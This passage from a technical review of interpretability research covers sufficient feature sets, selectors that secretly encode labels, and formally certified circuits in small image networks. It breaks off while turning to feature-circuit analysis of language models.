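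The MNIST results suggest that the selected pixels contribute little. With probabilistic masking, SST kept 0.65% of the pixels, or about five out of 784, and was 99.11% faithful. But Bassan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the random values stayed within a small range around the original ones. The digit therefore remained visible in the masked image, and the result shows little more than that faint noise on the other 779 pixels rarely changes the answer. When the other pixels were black instead, these sets preserved the class for only 8.16% of the images and the sets from robust masking for 11.82%, compared with about 10% for giving every image the same answer.

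Training against a black background gave more informative explanations. The sets covered 23.69% of the image, about 186 pixels, and passed the baseline test for 96.52% of the images and the other two tests for more than 98%. However, accuracy fell by 1.26 points.

SST did much worse when the free pixels were drawn uniformly from the whole range of values. On CIFAR-10, it kept 50.75% of the image and was 15.95% faithful. This experiment comes closest to a guarantee over a full box, but random draws are easier to withstand than the worst case.

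A size near 50% is suspicious because the selection scores start out around the threshold of 0.5, so about half the features pass it by chance before any training. Bassan and colleagues found that the size settled at 50% on MNIST as $\xi$ approached zero, and concluded that the selection output had hardly changed from its random starting point. The text explanations from probabilistic masking, with sizes of 49.7% and 53.69%, may be partly arbitrary for the same reason.

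A possible cause is the hard threshold used in the loss as printed. A tiny change in a selection score almost never changes $S$, so the derivative of $L_{\text{faith}}$ through $S$ is zero. Unless the program substitutes an approximate derivative, this loss trains the network to classify masked inputs but gives $h_2$ no direct signal about which features to keep.

### Selectors that encode the answer

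Five pixels could also be enough because the choice of pixels itself reveals the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, which trains a selector together with a separate predictor that receives only the selected features. With one pixel per MNIST image, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The selector identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected, and the predictor learned to decode that position. The paper also proves that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this kind of training never selects more than one feature.

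The same thing happens with text. In an experiment on beer reviews, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found signs that a selector was using some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a very simple example of such a code, with a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *FR* (2022) started training from selectors skewed to induce it. As the skew increased, the overlap between the selected words and those people had marked as relevant fell from an F1 score of 43.9 to 8.8, while accuracy hardly changed, from 87.2% to 87.6%.

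*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding precisely. An explanation shows the values $x_v = a$, and $E_v$ records whether the selector chose the features $v$. The explanation encodes if $E_v$ still carries information about the label $y$ once $x_v = a$ is known.

One of their examples has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. The selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. A predictor that knows this rule is right 90% of the time. Without the rule, a predictor that sees $a = 1$ can infer only a 70% chance that the label is 1, because half the time the label depends on $b$. The extra accuracy comes from $c$, which the explanation does not show.

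SST could learn such a code. Its two outputs share hidden layers, so the selection can depend on the predicted class, and the second pass trains $h_1$ to recover that class from the masked input. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes earlier work in which a selector given the class predicted from the full text learned the comma-and-full-stop code.

However, sharing layers may help. *FR* proposes a shared encoder as a remedy, and with it the overlap fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 in the same test. But *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites a 2022 argument that some of the proposed remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent codes.

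A code is unnecessary for the five MNIST pixels because the rest of the digit is still visible. A code is more plausible with baseline masking, where mask tokens show exactly which words the selector kept. On SNLI, the faithfulness of baseline-trained sets drops from 95.88% to 44.81% when random words replace the mask tokens. A code that depends on the mask tokens would cause such a drop, but so would random words that change the meaning of the sentences, and the published results can't distinguish the two explanations.

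EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, could help. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs, so the position of a mask carries no information about the class, and then uses this evaluator to judge the selected sets. Their REAL-X method trains the predictor the same way. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it trains the selector only afterwards, with the predictor fixed, so the two can't develop a code together.

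EVAL-X can still miss encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations for film reviews by choosing ten words that matched the predicted label, without otherwise using the model. These explanations scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, above the cut-off for detecting encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when explanations are limited in size, none may reach that score, and an encoding explanation can then score higher than a non-encoding one. They propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models generated for film reviews.

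### An adversary and a verifier

Another remedy adds an opponent to the training. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier, Arthur, that receives features chosen by one of two selectors. Merlin chooses features that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana chooses features from the same image to make Arthur answer wrongly. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the features and can answer "don't know".

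Suppose all pictures of boats and islands contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana can then show Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to reject both features, and Merlin has to find a feature that only one class contains.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the two-class version of this game. Let $\epsilon_M$ be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds when Arthur plays as well as possible against the best possible Morgana. Then Merlin's features fully determine the class on some subset containing at least $1 - \epsilon_M$ of the data.

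The restriction to part of the data matters. In the paper's example, one class contains six pictures of a single fish and one of six fruits, and the other contains six pictures of a single fruit and one of six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so over the whole collection, seeing a particular fish predicts the class no better than a coin toss. In practice, a trained network or an optimiser also has to play Morgana, and its failure to fool Arthur is a test result that doesn't prove he can't be fooled.

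A certified sufficient reason excludes these codes directly if the allowed variation is wide enough. A code relies on values that also occur in other classes, so any allowed input with those values and a different predicted class refutes the claim that they are sufficient. In the example, a picture of an island with sea around it refutes the claim that sea guarantees "boat". A background pixel that is black in every digit fails in the same way. A small ball around one image usually contains no such counterexample, and a single baseline state may not provide one either. SST reports its smallest sets under these same two conditions.

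### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

As of October 2026, no published work seems to apply SST to concepts or hidden units. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) also defines sufficiency over input features. Three related methods do select concepts during or after training.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) is the closest work, and it moves the Merlin-Arthur game from pixels to concepts, so that a nonlinear classifier decides from a few selected concepts alone. The selected concepts are therefore sufficient for the classifier's answer, but not for the whole system's. Merlin, the selector, sees all the concepts, so changing one he left out could lead him to select a different set. In SST the prediction comes from the full input, so the claim that $S$ is sufficient doesn't depend on what the selector would do on other inputs.

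*ReCBM* (2026) looks for one sufficient set of concepts per class. It treats the unselected concepts as unknown, reconstructs them from the selected ones, and adds concepts greedily until the set preserves both the reconstruction and the prediction. Sufficiency is measured on data and isn't guaranteed for an individual image. *AnyBottle* (2026) ranks the concepts for a task and trains a classifier that can decide from the top *k*, for any *k*. Easy inputs need only a few concepts. But the order is the same for every input, so an explanation that needs the twentieth concept also includes the nineteen before it. A confident prediction from the first twenty also doesn't prove that the rest couldn't change the answer.

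### A version for a hidden layer

To apply SST inside a network, one would add the second output to the head. For a representation $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, the head returns class scores $h_1(z)$ and a selection score $h_2(z)_i$ for each hidden unit. The mask sits between the encoder and the head, and the second pass reruns only the head on $(z_S; z'_{\bar S})$. The three loss terms stay the same.

Training can change hidden units but not pixels, which creates a problem if the encoder trains along with the head. $L_{\text{faith}}$ and $L_{\text{card}}$ together then reward the encoder for writing the class into a single unit, which would be sufficient for every decision without explaining any of them. The simplest safeguard is to train the encoder first and then freeze it.

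Freezing doesn't remove information that has already leaked into a concept score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a penalty that pulls each unit towards a value that depends only on its concept, for example $+\lambda$ if the concept is present and $-\lambda$ if it is absent. This reduces $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $j$ carries about the image beyond concept $j$.

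The replacement values $z'$ determine what the network learns to guarantee. In the bird example, wing has a weight of 4 and the constant term is −2, so wing alone is sufficient when the baseline is zero, and the cardinality loss would favour a set of one. If the free concepts can take any value in the box, every sufficient set needs at least two concepts. Random masking could take the free units' values from another image's representation, which keeps each unit on its natural scale. Many of the combined states would be unreachable, but the head would have been trained on such states. Bassan and colleagues count this as an advantage of SST for inputs.

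Robust masking would need separate limits for each unit instead of a single radius. With a linear head, the worst value of every free concept is known exactly, so $L_{\text{faith}}$ could use the true minimum of the score without an attack. With a deeper head, $L_{\text{faith}}$ could use a lower bound from interval arithmetic, which would favour sets that a verifier can prove sufficient.

After training, a verifier can check each proposed set with one query on the head. If the proof succeeds, the deletion algorithm only has to try the units in $S$ instead of all $n$. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also describes this algorithm for general networks.

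If the proof fails, one can rank the units by selection score and search for the fewest top-ranked units that form a sufficient set. When the allowed values form a box, adding units to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so a binary search works. For the 112 concepts in the bird model by Koh and colleagues, the search would need at most seven queries if the verifier decides each one. The certificate's validity doesn't depend on how the selector was trained, though a poor ranking can make the set longer.

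## Certifying a circuit over whole regions of inputs and activations

A sufficient reason over hidden units usually concerns one layer of a network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, more often study circuits, whose components can lie in several layers and feed into one another. They usually test a circuit by patching everything outside it and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays about the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace this sampling with proofs that cover continuous regions of inputs and activations.

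### Two guarantees for a circuit

Let $G$ be the graph of all the network's components, which may be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, and let $C$ be the circuit. Let $f_G(x)$ be the network's output scores on the input $x$, and let $f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha)$ be the scores when the components outside $C$ are fixed at the values $\alpha$ and those inside compute as usual.

A circuit is input-robust if it agrees with the network on every input in a region $\mathcal{Z}$, up to a tolerance $\delta$:

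$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}:\quad \|f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is fixed in advance, usually at zero, and $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small balls around a few chosen inputs.

A circuit is patching-robust if it runs on a fixed input $x_j$ and still agrees with the network whatever values the other components take from inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(\mathcal{Z}):\quad \|f_C(x_j \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta.$$

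The set $\mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains the activations that inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$ produce outside the circuit. The condition has to hold for each reference input $x_j$.

The AND/OR network computes the score $h_1 + h_2$ and outputs 1 when the score is at least 2. The table shows the score when the circuit is $\{h_1\}$ and $h_2$ is fixed.

| Input | Network's score | Circuit's score, $h_2 = 1$ | Circuit's score, $h_2 = 0$ |
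|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both versions are input-robust over all four inputs with $\delta = 1$. But the circuit always gives the network's answer when $h_2 = 1$, and gives a different answer on (1, 1) when $h_2 = 0$. For the reference input (1, 1), patching can set $h_2$ to either value, so $\{h_1\}$ is patching-robust with $\delta = 1$ but not with any smaller $\delta$.

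A circuit whose scores are close to the network's can therefore still choose a different class. The two decisions must match if every class score in the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the network's and the network's top class leads by more than $2\delta$. In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues bound only the score of the correct class, so another class could score higher in the circuit.

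### One query for two networks

Verifiers normally prove properties of a single network, but these guarantees require comparing a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, they copy the circuit, fix the missing components at $\alpha$, and feed the same input to the copy and the original, so that the combined network outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the scores differ by more than $\delta$, and the circuit is certified if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

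For patching robustness, the full network runs on a varying input $z$ while the circuit runs on $x_j$. Extra connections copy the full network's activations into the places outside the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's scores with the network's scores on $x_j$, which the program computes beforehand. To certify both guarantees at once, the encoding needs three branches: the circuit, the full network on the same input, and a second copy of the full network that supplies the patched values.

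### What a circuit holds fixed

Suppose all the circuit's candidate components lie in one hidden layer, and the layers after it are left intact and serve as the head. Running the circuit on $x_j$ gives the chosen components their present values. Patching robustness then requires that the other components cannot change the output much while those values are held fixed. This is close to the definition of a sufficient reason, except that it requires the scores to stay within a tolerance rather than the class to stay the same.

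However, patching requires only the patched part to be reachable, so it can produce combined states such as (1, 0) in the AND/OR network, which sufficiency over reachable activations excludes. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains all permitted inputs, patching robustness is therefore at least as strict as sufficiency over reachable activations. A box would be stricter still, because it also lets the patched components vary independently of one another.

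The difference between a sufficient reason and a circuit is larger when the components span several layers. A sufficient reason fixes the components' values, but a circuit fixes only how those values are computed. A neuron in the circuit that takes input from a patched neuron therefore changes value, and the certificate covers the effect of that change. One circuit can also cover many inputs, since its components compute new values for each. A sufficient reason stated in exact values applies only to inputs that produce those values.

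### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a network of six components. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bits, and $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network outputs $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$. The equal pairs cancel, which leaves $x_2$. Removing a component sets it to 0, and a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for all four inputs.

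| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | no proper subset is faithful | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinality-minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

Removing any single component from the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ makes it unfaithful. For example, removing $v_2$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$, which neither component computes alone. It has no redundant part, but it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$.

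Hadad and colleagues describe their quasi-minimal example as minimal in no stricter sense, but it is also locally minimal, because no single component can be removed without changing the function it computes. Without $v_1$ it outputs 0, without $v_2$ or $v_3$ it outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and without $v_4$ or $v_5$ it outputs $x_1$. The full set of six components is a better example, since $v_6$ can be removed but $v_1$ can't.

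### Three search procedures

The greedy procedure is the deletion algorithm applied to components. A component that cannot be removed early in the pass may become removable later, so an exhaustive version repeats the pass until a full pass removes nothing.

Binary search instead removes a block from the front of the list. If the remainder is faithful, the program tries a longer block, and otherwise a shorter one. The full network is faithful and the empty circuit isn't, so at some point along the list, removing one more item makes the circuit unfaithful. The search finds such a point. The last column of the table gives the results on the XOR network when each procedure tries to remove $v_6$ first, then $v_5$, and so on.

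| Procedure | Checks for $n$ components | What it guarantees | Result on the XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | quasi-minimal | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, 2 checks |
| Greedy, one pass | $n$ | visits a quasi-minimal circuit | $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, 6 checks |
| Exhaustive passes | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | locally minimal | $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, 11 checks |

Binary search happens to give the smallest circuit here, but it would return all six components in the opposite order. None of the procedures finds $\{v_1\}$, and changing the order doesn't help the greedy one, because it can never remove anything after $v_6$.

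### When a larger circuit is less faithful

The greedy procedure fails here because adding components can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, the circuit $\{v_1\}$ outputs $x_2$, but adding $v_2$ changes the output to $x_2 \oplus x_1$. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit that passes still passes after components are added. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit, by the same argument as for sufficient reasons.

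They also give a condition that makes the test monotonic. Both guarantees must hold at once, so the circuit must match the network on every input in $\mathcal{Z}$ while the other components take values from any input in a region $\mathcal{Z}'$ that contains $\mathcal{Z}$. The reachable activations over $\mathcal{Z}'$ must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that parts of two reachable states always combine into a reachable state.

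Ordinary networks can rarely meet this last requirement. The AND/OR network fails it because $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ are each reachable but never occur together. In a network with several layers, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so if every reachable set of first-layer activations had to be compatible with every reachable set of second-layer activations, the second layer couldn't vary at all.

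Monotonicity can indeed fail without this requirement. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and three hidden units,

$$v_1 = v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad v_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = v_1 - v_2 + v_3 = x.$$

The paper uses this example to show that the greedy procedure can stop too early with zero-patching, but the same problem occurs when the patched values come from another input $z'$. With only $v_3$ in the circuit, $v_1$ and $v_2$ both equal $z'$ and cancel, so the output is $x$. Adding $v_1$ changes the output to $2x - z'$. At zero tolerance, the greedy procedure therefore keeps all three units, although $v_3$ alone is enough.

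One repair, which Hadad and colleagues do not use, lets the components outside the circuit vary independently within a box computed by interval arithmetic. A component added to the circuit then computes a value in a range that the previous check already covered, so the larger circuit still passes. In the example, $\{v_3\}$ no longer passes because $v_1$ and $v_2$ need not cancel, and all three units are necessary. Certificates over this box also cover every patched activation from $\mathcal{Z}'$, but the circuits may be larger.

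### Blocking sets

The counterpart of a contrastive explanation for circuits is a blocking set, a set of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Removing the whole set therefore leaves no faithful circuit. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, we can check whether a set is blocking by removing it from the full network and seeing whether the rest fails the test. Hadad and colleagues prove that, in this case, the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets is a cardinality-minimal circuit.

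Their third algorithm uses this duality.

1. Test the removal of every single component, then every pair, then every triple, skipping sets that contain a known blocking set.
2. After each size, compute the smallest set that hits all the blocking sets found so far.
3. Check whether this hitting set is itself a faithful circuit. If it is, no faithful circuit is smaller.
4. If not, its size is a lower bound for every faithful circuit, and the search continues with larger sets.

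The removal tests don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. But a network with 34 components has 6,579 sets of up to three components to test.

The results again depend on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the full network. The algorithm would count each as a blocking set, combine them into $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, find that this circuit is faithful, and report it as the smallest possible, even though $\{v_1\}$ is enough.

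Hadad and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50 MNIST images, with sets of up to three components and 14 parallel workers. No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it. Some of the hitting sets also passed the check. However, their three-layer network almost certainly fails the closure requirement, so the theorem does not guarantee that these bounds are valid. The agreement is encouraging, but a smaller circuit that neither algorithm found could still exist.

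### Certified circuits in four networks

The main experiments use four small image networks from verification research. Three are classifiers, and the fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues chose three test images that the network handled correctly. For classifiers, all three images came from the same class. They collected 100 such groups for each network except the traffic-sign network, for which they collected 129. Each query to the verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a 45-second time limit.

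They ran the greedy procedure twice with missing components set to zero. In one run they checked agreement only on the three images, and in the other they certified it for every image within a small per-pixel distance of them. They then used the verifier to check how many of the sampled circuits also held over the whole region. The table gives average sizes.

| Network | Components | Distance | Sampled circuits: size, share certified | Certified circuits: size, time |
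|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5, 46.5% | 19.2, 50 minutes |
| MNIST, fully connected | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6, 19.2% | 15.8, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9, 27.6% | 29.6, 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, convolutional | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8, 9.5% | 6.8, 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives 31 as the number of MNIST neurons, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10.)

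All the circuits from the certified procedure hold over the region, because the procedure removes a component only after a successful proof. On average, they are only slightly larger than the circuits from the sampled searches, by less than one filter for traffic signs. The certified procedure was slower than the sampled searches, which took well under a second.

The low shares for sampled circuits are partly due to how the search works. It keeps removing components until the score difference at one of the three images is close to the tolerance, and it never tries a neighbouring image, so a slight change to the input can push the difference over the tolerance. A search that also tested random or adversarial images from the region, or one that used a stricter tolerance, would be a stronger baseline. Reducing the tolerance on MNIST from 2 to 0.5 raised the size of the sampled circuits from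 12.6 to 19.7 neurons, but Hadad and colleagues tested the larger circuits only at 0.5, so we don't know how many would have passed at 2.

A different measure of agreement also narrows the gap. When the MNIST circuit had to keep half of the top class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. They averaged 5.2 neurons, and the certified circuits averaged 12.0. This condition is closer to preserving the decision, although it ignores the other eight classes. When every score had to stay within 4 of its original value, 6% of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits averaged 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

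Certified circuits are mostly sampled circuits with extra components. For MNIST at a distance of 0.05, they contained on average 16.1 neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, and lacked only 0.13 that the sampled circuits contained. Some of the extra neurons can't be necessary. The main experiments test one class score, which depends only on the 24 hidden neurons and one output neuron. The certified circuits at this distance average 28.75 neurons, more than those 25, so some must include output neurons for other digits. The verifier evidently ran out of time, since the searches averaged 1,700 seconds and 34 queries at the 45-second limit would take 1,530.

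Hadad and colleagues also looked at what the extra components do. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit had four filters in the first layer, and the sampled circuit had only three of them. On an adversarial version of the picture, only the extra filter responded with strong positive values where most of the changes were. The researchers suggest that this filter may help stabilise the output, but one picture isn't enough to establish that, and the proof doesn't show what the filter does.

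### How far the patched activations vary

In a second set of experiments, Hadad and colleagues certified patching robustness and compared the results with those of two common patching methods, which replace activations with zero or with their average over 100 training images. Each cell gives the average circuit size and either the share certified or the time.

| Network | Distance | Zero | Average | Certified procedure |
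|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.005 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 3 minutes |

The shares leave out circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 2% of cases for TaxiNet and 31% for CIFAR-10. The true CIFAR-10 share for zero-patching could be anywhere between 32% and 63%, depending on how the timed-out cases would have turned out. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also keep 91% of the network's filters, so they do little to narrow down where the computation happens.

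On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others, even though the method is stricter, because the patched values come from images very close to the original. Neurons outside the circuit therefore keep nearly their normal values, which disturbs the output less than setting them to zero. The certified circuits shrink to 11.3 neurons at a distance of 0.005 and grow to 23.2 at 0.05. At a distance of zero, patching would change nothing, so the empty circuit would pass. One image in the experiment on minimal circuits produced an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

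The certificate thus shows that the neurons outside the circuit can vary a little without affecting the score, but not that the circuit can do the task without them, because they still carry most of their information about the image. The same problem affected sufficient subset training on MNIST, where five pixels appeared to be enough because the other pixels had barely changed. Interpretability researchers often remove the information in the outside neurons by patching in activations from a quite different input. To certify a circuit under such patching, the region would have to include images of other classes, which would make the proofs much harder.

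### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small circuit in a fully connected network is hard even without a verifier. They treat each neuron as a component and call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output with everything else set to zero, either for one input or for every possible input.

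| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Find one that is also subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |

As with the different kinds of sufficient reason, the complexity depends on how a candidate circuit is checked. Checking it on one input takes a single run of the circuit, but checking it on every input or over a ball requires a search.

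Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problem remains hard for shallow networks and that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. They obtain similar results for patching. Here the circuit takes its activations from one input, and the other neurons take theirs from each input on a finite list in turn. This checks patching robustness on samples, and finding a circuit of limited size that passes is NP-complete.

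Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find for one input because binary search needs only a few runs. Adolfi and colleagues use this ease to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and colleagues tries removing components one at a time and leaves each one out if the output changes little. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one component that matters and may include many unnecessary ones.

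These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but read the experiments so far as evidence against this possibility. They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. The deletion algorithm doesn't resolve this question because circuits with zero-patching aren't monotonic.

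### Work since February 2026

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies a different property, that a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method runs any discovery algorithm on random subsets of the examples and abstains on components for which the results are too unstable. This is useful because, as the paper reports, existing methods depend strongly on the chosen examples. But a stable circuit may still disagree with the network, and the paper's evidence for agreement is empirical.

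*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026) reports a solver-checked circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three edges and closes quotation marks. The proof covers a declared set of 1,280 prompts, not a continuous region. To make the model verifiable, the researchers removed its normalization steps after training and replaced some attention heads with short programs, so the certificate applies to the altered model.

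Scale remains the main obstacle. Hadad and colleagues point out that current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, and they expect certified circuit discovery to advance as verifiers do. Transformers are still difficult. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* described circuit verification as limited to small models. It also notes that a certificate does not identify one true circuit. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, all faithful on every input.

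The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that scaling up proofs will ever be enough, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC still supported work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others that uses an understanding of a small model's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. It sees such proofs as a step towards mathematical explanations that don't have to meet the standard of a full proof.

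## What certified sufficient sets could add to circuit analysis of language models

The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified have fewer than a hundred components. Language model researchers look for circuits in far larger networks, often using units that they must first learn from data, and test those circuits on example prompts.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at each position, and every layer adds to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its MLP, a small fully connected network, processes each position separately.

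### Features and their error terms

Single neurons make poor units for a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which writes one of the model's internal vectors $x$ as a sum of learned directions $v_i$:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

The weights $f_i(x)$ are the feature activations, nearly all of which are zero for any one input, and $b$ is a constant. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum misses. SpLiCE splits CLIP's vectors in a similar way, but its directions come from words, whereas an SAE learns its directions from activations and people name them afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is active.

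In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The SAEs' error terms accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in $x$.

A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

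| Model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

### How researchers test a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues treat features and error terms alike as nodes of the network. They estimate how much replacing each node's value would change some measure $m$, such as the difference in log-probability between "is" and "are", and keep the nodes with large effects. To test the resulting circuit $C$, they set every other node to its average value and compute

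$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's average.

On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit they labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

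Each attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoder features and left out the error terms. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, all of which the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To draw a graph, they add the error terms back at every point and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

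Two scores therefore measure how much of a graph runs through features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features. One example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Pruning makes a graph readable but less complete. For another prompt, going from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

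Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weights models, and later work has refined the transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Distributing the active features across layers, instead of fixing the number in each layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. The design with the second-best replacement score had the worst reconstruction error but more active features, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate copy of the model.

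Other researchers still use whole attention heads and MLPs as units. *MechRL* (2026) looks for circuits behind twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. It replaces the activation on every connection outside the circuit with the one from an altered prompt, then compares the next-token distributions before and after this change. All these methods test sufficiency on sampled prompts, and their results are mostly averages, which can hide prompts where the circuit fails.

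### The score depends on the ablation

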